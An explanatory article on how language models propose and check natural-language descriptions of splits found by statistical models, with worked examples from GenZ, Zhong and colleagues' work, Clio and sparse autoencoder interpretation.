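# Using a language model to describe what separates two groups found by a statistical model

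## The task and its three parts

A statistical model can use numbers to divide a collection of texts, images or other things into two groups without describing what separates them. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue it and answer questions about it, can often describe the difference. It receives examples from both groups and returns a short phrase that should be true of one group more often than of the other. A second program or a person then tests the phrase on other items. The phrase is a feature, true or false of each item, that a person can read and a statistical model can use. Researchers have applied this procedure to film ratings, house prices, spam messages and the questions people ask chatbots.

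*GenZ* (Jojic and Jojic, 2025) illustrates the central step with ten films. The positive group holds *Armageddon*, *The Rock*, *Lethal Weapon 4*, *Con Air* and *Twister*. The negative group holds *Mystic River*, *Lost in Translation*, *Collateral*, *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Big Fish*. The prompt has the language model describe the films in both groups first and then answer the question "What characteristic/feature separates the positive group?"

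Jojic and Jojic print the question without an answer. One possible answer, "is an action or disaster film", fits well, though *Collateral*, a thriller about a contract killer, is a borderline case. "Came out before 2000" fits even better, because the positive films date from 1996 to 1998 and the negative ones from 2003 and 2004. Ten films are too few to show which phrase is right. A romance from 1997 or an action film from 2004 would help tell them apart, so the procedure needs a test on items outside the prompt. The two phrases may also both be right. GenZ eventually produced 27 descriptions for its film data, including one about action-adventure films and another about films from 1995 to 2000.

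### Who does what

An *item* is one thing to describe, such as a film, a house listing or a sentence. A *split* divides the items into a positive and a negative group. It can come from a statistical model or from existing labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". A *description* is a short phrase that is true or false of a single item, like "is a historical war film". The *proposer* is the language model that receives examples from both groups and suggests descriptions. The *checker* is a model or a person that judges whether a description is true of each item. The *target* is whatever the statistical model predicts about each item.

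In GenZ's film experiment, the items are the 512 most-watched films in a Netflix dataset, each given only as a title and a year. The target is a list of 32 numbers that summarises how viewers rated the film. The statistical model predicts those numbers from the features it has so far, then splits the films into two groups according to its prediction errors. The proposer, GPT-5, receives a few films from each group and returns a description. The checker, GPT-4, receives the description with one film or a batch of films, and marks each film 1 if the description is true of it and 0 if not. Those marks become a new feature in the statistical model, which estimates how far each of the 32 numbers should shift when the description is true.

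The proposer's prompt contains no ratings and none of the 32 numbers, so the proposer can work even when a language model could not interpret the target, as long as the items are familiar or come with enough text. The checker's prompt leaves out the groups. If it included them, the checker could repeat the split, and its agreement with the split would be worthless as evidence. Checking also takes most of the computation, because the checker judges each of the 512 films against each of the 27 descriptions, for a total of 13,824 judgements.

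### Embeddings and posteriors

The 32 numbers are an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an item, arranged so that similar items get similar lists. What counts as similar depends on the data. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain how to build embeddings from ratings alone, using more than 100 million ratings that Netflix released for a contest in 2006. Every film gets a list $q$ and every viewer a list $p$ of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the predicted rating, relative to the film's average. With lists of two numbers, a film at $(1, -0.5)$ and a viewer at $(2, 1)$ give $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ stars above average. An algorithm adjusts all the lists until the predictions come close to the known ratings, with a penalty on large entries so that the lists don't fit noise.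 Jojic and Jojic use a related technique, singular value decomposition, on a table of 480,189 users and 17,770 films, with a zero for each film a user didn't rate. Two films get similar lists when mostly the same people rated them in similar ways, even if their plots differ.

A *posterior* is a probability revised in the light of evidence. In GenZ it is the probability that an item belongs to the positive group once its target has been taken into account. Take a film and the description "is an action film". Suppose the checker answers yes, and its *error rate*, the estimated probability that its judgement differs from the group the statistical model assigns, is 0.1. On that evidence alone the film is in the positive group with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Now suppose the film's 32 numbers are 20 times likelier for a film in the negative group. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

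$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{20} = 0.45$$

Odds of 0.45 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.31, so the film moves to the negative group even though the checker classified it as an action film. Jojic and Jojic treat such a disagreement as a sign that the wording may need to change. Before any description exists, they set the error rate to 0.5 so that only the target determines the split.

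### Why divide the work

The statistical model can use every rating in the table, but it outputs numbers that somebody has to interpret. Koren and colleagues did this by eye, plotting films along the two strongest directions in the Netflix data and naming the ends. One end of the second direction held "mainstream formulaic films", such as *Armageddon* and *Runaway Bride*, and the other held quirky independent films, such as *Punch-Drunk Love*. Someone who looked only at *Armageddon* might have called the mainstream end "action films", which would have been wrong because *Runaway Bride* is a romantic comedy.

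Methods that output words can be almost as opaque. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, on questions that users had put to ChatGPT. One topic was labeled "ar prompt description detailed". They had to read the underlying messages to work out that these users wanted prompts for an image generator. Their own method, which has a language model write the descriptions, produced "requesting graphic design prompts". Zhong points out in a blog post that ordinary regression starts only after somebody has thought up the features and marked every item for each one. Language models can now do both jobs.

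In 2022, the whole collection would not fit in a language model's prompt. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, whose prompt could hold 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for five texts from each group. Prompts can now be vastly longer, but a model may still be unable to combine all the items in them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) filled prompts with short texts that are easy to classify one at a time and asked questions about the whole set, such as which label was most common. Across the benchmark, which also includes long game transcripts, most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The difficulty was in finding and combining the relevant information rather than in labelling single texts. Bertsch and colleagues note that a system could in theory solve the short-text tasks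 by labelling each text in a separate call and counting the labels with ordinary code. A checker that judges items one by one works this way.

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found a related limit in a much simpler task, asking 205 models to count identical symbols in a row. Exact counting broke down at a median of 50 symbols, and no model whose limit they could determine counted past 627. Between release years, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text the models could take in grew about 80-fold. The result applies only indirectly to film titles, which differ from one another and so help a model keep its place. Still, it is a reason not to trust a model's estimate of how often something occurs in a long list.

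The other limit is what a language model could have learned in training. It may have been trained on a lot of text about *Star Wars* and *E.T.* but not on the pattern of ratings in this table. One of GenZ's descriptions picks out films with music by John Williams, which span several genres. When Jojic and Jojic asked GPT-5 directly for useful film features, it suggested mostly features of genre, plot and tone, and its list included no composers.

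### Match, prediction and cause

People can mean three different things when they say that a description "explains" a split, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that the description matches the split, meaning it is true of more items in the positive group than in the negative one. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues call this validity in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023). They measure it on *held-out items*, which were not used to find the split or to write or select the description. The difference between the groups can be real but small. In a collection of people's written accounts of happy moments, women's entries "mention children or family" more often than men's, but only by 8 percentage points. With groups of equal size, someone guessing the writer's sex from that description would be right about 54% of the time.

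A good description may mean one that helps to predict the target, and whether it helps depends on what the statistical model already contains. GPT-5's suggestions for predicting house prices included "House has 4 or more bedrooms", although Jojic and Jojic's regression already used the number of bedrooms as an input. Such a description could separate more expensive houses from cheaper ones quite well and still add very little to the predictions. A description that matches its split only roughly may improve them if nothing else in the model provides the same information.

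Or they may mean that the description names the cause of the pattern. Neither a good match nor a better prediction shows that it does. Zhong and colleagues (2023) imagine comparing high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones and getting the description "achieves higher scores", which matches perfectly but doesn't explain why the essays scored higher. The happy moments are a subtler case. Family may matter more to the women's happiness, or the women may just mention people of every kind more often, including family. Either would produce the same difference in the texts.

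Testing whether a feature causes an outcome requires changing the feature and seeing whether the outcome changes. In their 2022 paper, Zhong and colleagues ran their system on a dataset of spam and ordinary text messages, and it produced the description that the spam had more hyperlinks. They then took ten of their own research messages containing links and gave them to a spam classifier trained on that dataset. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but marked all ten as not spam after the links were removed. Ten messages is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain unless the links caused the classifications. The result is evidence about the classifier and doesn't show that a link makes a message spam.

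Nobody can run that experiment on the films, since it would mean releasing *Twister* in 2004 and collecting the ratings again. Jojic and Jojic measured how well the descriptions predict embeddings for films outside the training set. This doesn't establish why viewers rated films as they did, though they write that their system discovers "the features important to the audience". A film's release date might predict its embedding because viewers preferred films of a certain age, or because people who joined Netflix at different times rated different films. The second explanation is possible because missing ratings were replaced with zeros, so the embedding partly reflects who rated a film at all.

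### Where the method comes from

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues described the task as "learning a natural language hypothesis", or finding, among all possible phrases, the one that best tells two groups of texts apart. They saw this as difficult because phrases can't be improved by small numerical steps, as regression weights can, and because a person normally has to judge whether a phrase is true of a text. Their proposer searched for phrases, and their checker, which they called a verifier, replaced the human judges. The groups were given in advance, and each phrase compared two texts, as in "is longer in sentence length". The 2023 paper added a statement of what the user wanted to learn, so that the proposer could skip irrelevant differences.

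In 2024, Zhong and colleagues made the descriptions part of the statistical model. Each description became a function that returns 1 or 0 for a single item, so it could be used in an equation like any other variable. The groups also no longer had to be known beforehand. In their clustering model, for example, an algorithm looks for a direction in the embedding space that helps explain the data, a language model describes that direction in words, and the algorithm refits the statistical model with the new description.

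GenZ kept the alternation between fitting and naming but applied it to targets that are lists of numbers, such as the 32 numbers it predicts for each film. The usual method of showing a language model the items that a classifier got wrong doesn't work for these targets, because the error for each film is a different list of 32 numbers rather than a simple right or wrong. Jojic and Jojic instead had the statistical model sort the films into two groups by the correction that their predictions need, and showed the language model only the films.

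## Obtaining the split from a statistical model

Sometimes the data is already split, as with text messages labelled as spam or not spam, and the only remaining task is to describe how the two groups differ. Without labels, one can cluster similar items, rank items along a fitted direction in embedding space, or use a model's prediction errors to find a hidden 0/1 variable that would improve the predictions. Unlike a label, a hidden variable has no name, only a value of 0 or 1 for each item, and there may be no phrase that describes it.

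### Labels and clusters

A label's name can be misleading, which is one reason to describe a labelled split. Zhong and colleagues (2022) tested their system on 54 two-class text datasets for which people had already described the positive class. For 76% of them, at least one of the system's top five descriptions matched a human one or came close. The system improved on the accepted description of SUBJ, a well-known dataset that several research groups had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review" and the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film". SUBJ does in fact consist of 5,000 snippets of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb, so a classifier could do well on it just by recognising the style of a film review.

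Choosing a cut-off turns a numerical score into a label. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues split a set of images at the median of a memorability score, which measured how well people remembered having seen each image. This puts images just above the median in the same group as the most memorable ones, so many images near the boundary will show the difference only faintly.

With clusters, researchers usually make one cluster the positive group and everything else the negative group. Zhong and colleagues (2022) did this with 9,992 sentences from Wikipedia, which an algorithm had sorted into 64 clusters by their embeddings. For each of ten random clusters, one of the researchers read 20 sentences and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's top five descriptions. Crowd workers compared sentences from inside and outside each cluster and judged which fit the description better. On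 average, they chose the inside sentence 80% of the time with the system's description and 77% with the researcher's. The comparison slightly favors the system because a person chose among its five descriptions, and ten clusters is a small sample.

The negative group matters because a phrase can be true of a whole cluster without distinguishing it from other clusters. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot Claude, clusters short summaries of conversations and has a language model write a title for each cluster. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, the model receives a random sample from the cluster and a contrasting sample from other clusters. In *Clio* (2024), reviewers judged 99% of the titles accurate for 100 clusters of ordinary conversations. They checked whether a title reflected the cluster's contents,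 which is a weaker requirement than distinguishing it from the others. One top-level title, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", is surely accurate, but it would fit most of what people ask a chatbot. For 83 clusters of conversations that safety software had flagged, 96% of the titles were accurate, and the most common fault was describing the type of harm too generically.

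*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sorts chosen and rejected responses into clusters and compares a cluster with the rest. If the chosen responses are longer throughout the dataset, features that correlate with length will be associated with the chosen responses in nearly every cluster. Subtracting the average outside the cluster removes this shared association and leaves what is specific to the cluster.

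Clusters in an embedding space may not match the content of the items. An earlier paper reported that language models' metaphors about time fall into two main clusters, one of them about weaving. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) sorts that paper's responses by the image each one uses. One image dominates, and the rest form a long tail of small groups. Weaving accounts for only 3.3% of the responses and isn't the second most common image.

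### A direction in embedding space

A direction gives every item a score instead of placing it inside or outside a group. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues used directions to get round the problem that nobody can improve a phrase by small numerical steps. During fitting, they replace each description's 0/1 function with a dot product, the same multiply-and-add operation that Koren and colleagues used to predict film ratings:

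$$[\text{the description is true of } x] \;\approx\; v \cdot e_x$$

Here $e_x$ is the embedding of text $x$, and $v$ is a vector with the same number of entries. Both are scaled to unit length, so their dot product lies between −1 and 1. The replacement is called a *continuous relaxation* because it turns a choice among separate options into a choice among smoothly varying numbers. Gradient descent can then fit $v$ by repeatedly calculating how a slight change in each entry would affect the model's error and adjusting all the entries slightly to reduce it.

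The definition of error depends on the statistical model. In clustering, the vectors start as the embeddings of randomly chosen texts. The algorithm then alternates ten times between assigning texts to clusters and moving each vector towards the embeddings of the texts in its cluster. In a model of texts over time, a vector is useful if its high-scoring texts become more or less common as time passes.

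To turn a vector back into words, Zhong and colleagues draw a sample of texts and sort it by dot product. A language model receives the sorted list with the scores and suggests descriptions of the texts at the high end. The checker then applies each suggestion to the texts, and the suggestions whose zeros and ones correlate best with the dot products go forward. Suppose the fitted vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and there are four texts, with made-up embeddings of two numbers each:

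| Text | Embedding | Dot product | "is about a match or a player" | "is about sport" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer rumour | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Football ticket prices | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Cake recipe | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the dot products is 0.75 for "is about a match or a player" and 0.96 for "is about sport", so "is about sport" ranks higher. The narrower phrase fits the top of the list just as well, but it groups the ticket prices with the cake recipe.

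Zhong and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known descriptions. They scored the results by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the items that fit a new description match those that fit the original. The average across five clustering datasets was 0.64. It fell to 0.56 when they ignored the vectors and tried random suggestions from the language model, and to 0.50 when they kept the vectors but used embeddings that hold no information about which texts are similar. In the time-series tests, shuffling the order of the texts cut the average from 0.64 to 0.47, so the statistical model had evidently contributed information that no single text contains.

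The embedding also limits what this method can find, because a vector can rank items only by properties that the embedding encodes, at least roughly, along a straight line. Splits can also come from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding or a model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. The same limit applies to these features.

### GenZ's hidden features

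GenZ doesn't use embeddings of the items' content to find a split. (The film embeddings are its targets.) In the notation of Jojic and Jojic, an item $s$ has a list of hidden features $z$, each 0 or 1, and the features predict the target $y$:

$$s \rightarrow z \rightarrow y$$

The features are hidden because neither the checker's answers nor the target settles them. The checker may misjudge a film, and a description may capture the underlying pattern only roughly. Both kinds of mismatch go into the error rate. If $h_i$ is the checker's answer for description $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error rate, then

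$$p(z_i \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon_i & \text{if } z_i = h_i \\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if } z_i \neq h_i \end{cases}$$

If the error rate is 0.1, for instance, and the checker answers "no", the probability that $z_i = 1$ is still 0.1. Using one rate for both answers is a simplification that works badly for rare features. If the checker finds that a description applies to 12 of 512 films, an error rate of 0.1 implies that about 50 of the other 500 also belong to the positive group.

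The other half of the model predicts the target from the features $z$ using a function $f(z)$, which is either a weighted sum or a small neural network. It treats the target as normally distributed around that prediction, with a separate standard deviation for each number in the target.

Fitting this exactly would be slow. A film with 27 features has $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, possible lists of zeros and ones, and the exact probability of its target is a sum over all of them. Jojic and Jojic instead give each feature its own posterior $q_i$, as if the features were independent of one another once the target is known. They then maximise a quantity that can never exceed the true log probability:

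$$\log p(y \mid s) \;\geq\; E_q[\log p(y \mid z)] + E_q[\log p(z \mid s)] - E_q[\log q(z)]$$

$E_q$ means an average over the features, weighted by their posteriors. The first term is high when the features predict the target well, and the second is high when they agree with the checker. The last term, including its minus sign, is high when the posteriors are uncertain, so it keeps them away from 0 and 1 unless the evidence is strong. The two sides are equal when the posteriors are exact.

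The algorithm raises the right-hand side by alternating between two steps. It updates the posteriors while the rest of the model stays fixed, then refits the model while the posteriors stay fixed. This is a form of expectation–maximisation, or EM, a standard method for models with hidden variables. The posterior update is equation 11 of the paper, here in simpler notation:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(L_0 - L_1 + \ell_0 - \ell_1)}$$

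$L_1$ and $L_0$ are the log probabilities of the target if $z_i = 1$ and if $z_i = 0$. In principle both average over the other features, but in their experiments Jojic and Jojic set each of those features to its more likely value. $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the log probabilities of $z_i = 1$ and $z_i = 0$ given the checker's answer and the error rate. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so adding terms in the exponent is equivalent to multiplying odds.

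Take a house with a price of about \$540,000. GenZ predicts the natural logarithm of the price, so $y = 13.2$. Suppose the model predicts 12.8 (about \$362,000) if the house lacks some feature and 13.1 (about \$489,000) if it has it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prediction misses by 0.4 without the feature and by 0.1 with it, and the bell curve gives

$$L_1 - L_0 = \frac{0.4^2 - 0.1^2}{2 \times 0.2^2} = 1.875$$

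The price is therefore $e^{1.875}$, or about 6.5, times likelier if the house has the feature. At an error rate of 0.5, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are equal and cancel, so the price alone determines the posterior:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.875}} \approx 0.87$$

Now suppose that a description exists, the checker answers "no", and the error rate is 0.1. Then $\ell_0 - \ell_1 = \log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$, and the posterior falls to

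$$q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.875 + 2.197}} \approx 0.42$$

The checker's "no" just outweighs the price. A "yes" would have raised the posterior to 0.98.

After updating the posteriors, the algorithm refits $f$ and the standard deviations, then sets each error rate to the average disagreement between the posteriors and the checker's answers. Suppose four houses have posteriors of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the checker answers yes, yes, yes and no. The disagreements are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the new error rate is their average, 0.275.

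The checker may be right about a house even when its answer disagrees with the posterior. Jojic and Jojic imagine the description "historical war movie" in a dataset where viewers respond to films about real historical events, with or without a war. For a film about a peaceful historical event, the checker correctly answers "no", while the ratings push the posterior towards 1. The error rate rises because the description is too narrow.

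### A split before there is a description

An error rate of 0.5 also lets GenZ find a split when the checker has no description to apply. Whatever the checker might have answered, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ would both be $\log 0.5$, so its answer drops out of equation 11. The algorithm is free to put each item in whichever group makes its target easier to predict. Jojic and Jojic build their basic procedure, Algorithm 1, on this. To add feature number $i$ to a model that already has $i - 1$ descriptions, it works as follows:

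1. Fix the new feature's error rate at 0.5 and set its posterior to 0.5 for every item.
2. Update the posteriors for every item with equation 11. Then turn each posterior into a 0 or a 1, either by rounding or by a random draw.
3. Refit the prediction function and the standard deviations, and re-estimate the error rates of the old features. Leave the new one at 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
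5. Form a positive group from items whose posterior for the new feature is above a high threshold, and a negative group from items below a low one. Give examples from both groups to the proposer.
6. Have the checker apply the proposer's description to every item.

The published pseudocode lists only the old features in the step 2 update. This must be a mistake, because otherwise the new feature's posteriors would stay at 0.5 and both groups would be empty. According to an accompanying comment, all $i$ features take part.

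The new feature also needs a nonzero starting weight. If it had no effect on the prediction, equation 11 would return 0.5 for every item and the procedure could not begin to separate them. A random weight is enough, even a poor one. Suppose the items are the numbers 0 to 7, each its own target, and the random start predicts 0 for items without the feature and 1 for items with it. The numbers 1 to 7 are closer to 1, so they form the positive group. Refitting moves the two predictions to the group averages, 0 and 4. Only 3 to 7 are now closer to the higher prediction, so they become the positive group, and the predictions move to 1 and 5. The next round leaves 4 to 7 in the positive group, with predictions of 1.5 and 5.5, and further rounds change nothing. This alternation is close to running *k*-means clustering on the prediction errors with two clusters. *k*-means is a standard algorithm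 that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest cluster average and recomputes the averages.

Adding features one at a time makes the model easier to initialize. Each feature's posterior depends on all the others, so if the model began with 27 undescribed features, they would have to be inferred all at once. Jojic and Jojic compare their approach to boosting, in which each new component of a model is fitted mainly to the errors of the earlier ones.

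### Recovering binary digits

The numbers 0 to 7 also show what happens when the algorithm runs again. The first split is at 4, and a language model could describe the positive group as "is 4 or more". The model now predicts 1.5 for the lower numbers and 5.5 for the higher ones. The remaining errors follow the same pattern in both halves, so the second split puts 2, 3, 6 and 7, where the prediction is too low, against 0, 1, 4 and 5, where it is too high:

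| Number | Prediction after first split | Error | Prediction after second split | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

The second group has a simple description, even though its numbers look unrelated. It contains the numbers with a 1 in the twos place when written in binary. The remaining error is half a unit up or down, and a third split, between odd and even numbers, removes it. The three features are the three binary digits, and the prediction is $4z_1 + 2z_2 + z_3$.

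Jojic and Jojic ran the experiment on the numbers 0 to 511, given as text strings, with GPT-5 as the proposer. The first description was "Integers greater than or equal to 256", and the model then predicted 383.5 for those numbers and 127.5 for the rest. Nine runs of Algorithm 1 recovered all nine binary digits, and the model then predicted every number perfectly. In the two sets of runs they print, the descriptions differ in wording and in which side counts as positive. For example, the fourth feature covers numbers whose 32s digit is 1 in one set and 0 in the other. The direction depends on the random starting weights, and the regression adjusts by changing the sign of a weight.

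The experiment shows that the algorithm works from coarse to fine. Each split targets the largest remaining errors, and the typical error halves with every new digit. The experiment also shows that GPT-5 can recognise a pattern like "remainder 2 or 3 when divided by 4" from examples.

This is an easy case, though. The target is an exact sum of nine yes-or-no features, each worth twice as much as the next, so one split is clearly the best at each stage. The proposer's input also includes the target, since the items are the numbers themselves, and binary notation is familiar to any language model. House prices and film ratings are noisier, and the features that affect them interact. A swimming pool may add more to the price of a house in Arizona than in Illinois, and a split of all the houses can mix several such effects. Jojic and Jojic therefore used a variant, Algorithm 2, for their house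 and film experiments, which takes both groups from items with identical values on all earlier features.

### Targets with many numbers

When the target is a single number, a language model can work directly from the worst predictions. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, give it the items with the largest errors, along with each item's inputs, true value and signed error. One of their datasets records the protein yield of test-tube reactions with different ingredients. For one reaction, the basic model predicted a yield of 0.58, but the true yield was 0.72, an error of +0.14. The language model found that errors like this tended to occur with high levels of two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, and wrote a formula that multiplies the two. After further refinement, the corrections raised the share of variation the model accounts for from 0.41 to 0.65.

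An error of +0.14 is easy to interpret: the prediction was too low. GenZ's 32-number errors for films aren't, and calling a film "badly predicted" doesn't help much, because two films can be equally badly predicted in opposite ways. Suppose the target has just two numbers and four films have these errors:

| Film | Error in first number | Error in second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | −0.4 |
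| B | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| C | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| D | −1.1 | +0.4 |

All four errors are about the same size, so a list of the worst predictions would include all four films without showing how they differ. A split separates A and B, which both need a correction of about $(+1.0, -0.5)$, from C and D, which need the reverse. After those corrections, no error is larger than 0.1 in either number. The proposer receives the titles of A and B as one group and those of C and D as the other.

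When the target is a single number, as in the house data, GenZ's groups are simply the houses that cost more than the current model predicts and those that cost less. Rezaei and Krishnan's approach can get more information from each error in this case, because it uses the error's size as well as its sign. But their formulas combine inputs already in the table, whereas GenZ searches for features that nobody has recorded yet.

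Jojic and Jojic observe that earlier work on targets made up of many numbers had usually abandoned learning from individual items. For instance, researchers on one 2024 project to predict brain scans asked a language model which features were likely to matter, then selected from its suggestions.

### Splits that no phrase describes

Splitting errors into two groups can remove much of their variance even when the errors are pure noise. If the errors of a one-number target follow a bell curve, dividing the items by the sign of the error and correcting each half by its average error removes $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance. This happens because the split uses the target itself. The correction helps with new items only if a checker without access to the target can reproduce the split from the items' content.

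GenZ is especially prone to this problem because each item gets its own zero or one, and similar items need not get the same value. A direction in embedding space is more restrictive because texts with similar embeddings get similar scores, so the texts at the top of the list will usually have something in common. Even so, Zhong and colleagues warn that a cluster of embeddings may be uninterpretable.

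A split can also reflect a real pattern that is hard to describe briefly. For example, buyers might pay extra for new houses in the city and for old houses in the country. If all four combinations of age and location are equally common, half the houses in the expensive group are new, and so are half the houses in the cheap group. "Is new" therefore doesn't separate the groups, and neither does "is in the city". A description that separates them has to combine age and location, and a proposer with a handful of examples may not find it.

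*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) finds hidden variables through statistical tests on observed items that measure something in common. A variable found this way "carries no name of its own", so the paper treats naming as a separate problem. A language model writes the names, and the paper judges them by comparing each one with the name of the published variable that covers the most items in the group. In the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the discovered groups cut across the published categories, so the best match covers only about half of a group's items and even the reference name is a rough fit.

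Other methods write descriptions first and then use them to form the clusters, so every cluster already has a description. In *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) have a language model propose descriptions from part of a collection and check each text against each description. They then choose a set of descriptions that covers most texts with little overlap.

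Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a language model compare items two at a time and write down how they differ and which one has more of each quality. Another call merges the different wordings into a shared list of features. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each item has each feature. If the first item of a pair scores higher than the second by $\Delta$, and the comparison mentions the feature, the model gives the first item a probability of

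$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta + \beta)}}$$

of coming out ahead, where $\beta$ corrects for any tendency to favour the item in one position. A larger difference also makes a mention more likely, so silence about a feature counts as evidence that the two items are similar. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered every one of the planted features it was meant to find.

Neither method derives its candidates from errors in predicting a target, so both depend on what a language model identifies in the items. A link like the one behind GenZ's John Williams description would be easy to miss when comparing two films.

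## Choosing which examples to show

The proposer sees only a few items from each group, and in most splits the groups overlap. The right description is false of some positive items and true of some negative ones, so a random handful can easily point to something else. Suppose it is true of 60% of the positive group and 30% of the negative group. Five random items from each side fit it perfectly only if all five positives have the property and all five negatives lack it:

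$$0.6^5 \times 0.7^5 \approx 0.013$$

The right description fits all ten examples in about one prompt in 77, and at least eight of them in only 26% of prompts. Wrong descriptions have many chances to fit by luck. A phrase that is unrelated to the split and true of half of all items will fit at least eight of the ten examples in 5.5% of prompts, so out of 100 such phrases, five or six will fit that well in an average prompt.

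Suppose the examples come from the tails, the items that belong most clearly to each group, and the description is true of 95% of the positives there and 5% of the negatives. The chance that it fits all ten examples rises to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Repeating the draw also helps. Ten prompts with examples from the tails almost certainly include at least one perfect fit, compared with a 12% chance for ten prompts with random examples.

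Larger samples should also help. With five items per group, the observed gap between the groups for an unrelated phrase has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so a true gap of 30 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 40 per group, the standard deviation falls to 11 points and the true gap stands out. But the proposer would have to keep a rough count over 80 items, which language models do badly, though a cleaner sample makes the task easier.

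### Finding the clear cases

GenZ (Jojic and Jojic) uses two posterior thresholds to leave out unclear cases and caps the number of examples from each group at $n_e$. Its pseudocode gives no values for these three settings and doesn't specify which items to keep when more than $n_e$ qualify.

In the earlier house example, the model predicted a log price of 12.8 without the feature and 13.1 with it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Before any description exists, the log odds of the positive group rise by $0.3/0.2^2 = 7.5$ for each unit of log price above the midpoint, 12.95. A posterior of 0.9 corresponds to log odds of 2.2. For houses with those two predictions, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore keep houses priced above about \$564,000 or below about \$314,000 and drop the rest. The \$540,000 house is dropped because its posterior is 0.87, slightly below the upper threshold.

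The same thresholds may exclude few examples when the target has many numbers. If each of the 32 numbers for a film favours the positive group by odds of only 1.2 to 1, the combined odds are $1.2^{32}$, or about 340 to 1, and the posterior is 0.997. Most films could then pass a threshold of 0.9, including some that aren't very clear cases.

A posterior for a new feature also depends only on the target. A house may have a surprisingly high price because the seller was optimistic, and it will look like an ideal example of the positive group despite having nothing in common with the other houses in it.

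In 2022, Zhong and colleagues ranked items by their content instead. They trained a version of the language model RoBERTa to predict which group each text came from, and used its confidence to measure how typical the text was. They then drew examples from the most typical 5% of each group, from the most typical 20%, and from the whole group. For each pool, they filled prompts with ten random sets of texts and asked for two completions per prompt, which gave 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidate descriptions. The systems they compared differed in the size and training of the proposer and in whether a checker re-ranked the candidates. All of them used the same three pools, so the comparison doesn't show which pool produced the best descriptions.

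Choosing the most typical texts can also mislead, because the classifier will use whatever separates the groups, however trivial. If the positive texts end with a web address more often, the most typical 5% may be full of web addresses. The rule also needs large groups, since 5% of 2,000 texts is 100 but 5% of 60 is three.

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues sorted a random sample of the whole collection, so their lists include texts from the middle of the ranking. These texts give the proposer some idea of where the property stops, but a random sample contains few positives if the property is rare. In DBPedia, one of their test collections, a typical topic such as animals covers about 7% of the texts, so a sorted list of 50 would include three or four texts about it.

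### When the extremes are too narrow

The most extreme items may share something that the rest of the group lacks. In the earlier sports example, "is about a match or a player" fits the two highest-scoring texts, and only the lower-scoring text about ticket prices shows that the property is broader.

The best evidence on which examples to show comes from work on sparse autoencoders. A feature of such a network is active on some texts and silent on the rest, which splits the texts into two groups, and the active texts can be ranked by how strongly the feature responds. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a proposer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short texts on which a feature was active. They used either the strongest texts, a random sample of all the active ones, or a sample from each tenth of the range of strengths,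 and compared the resulting descriptions on more than 500 features. For each feature, a checker had to distinguish 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of the range, from 100 texts on which the feature was silent.

Descriptions based on the strongest texts had the lowest average accuracy. They were better at excluding inactive texts but missed many of the weakly active ones. Descriptions based on the whole range were also less accurate on weakly active texts, but the drop was smaller. Random and spread-out samples scored about the same. Some descriptions based on wide samples, however, were too broad to mean much.

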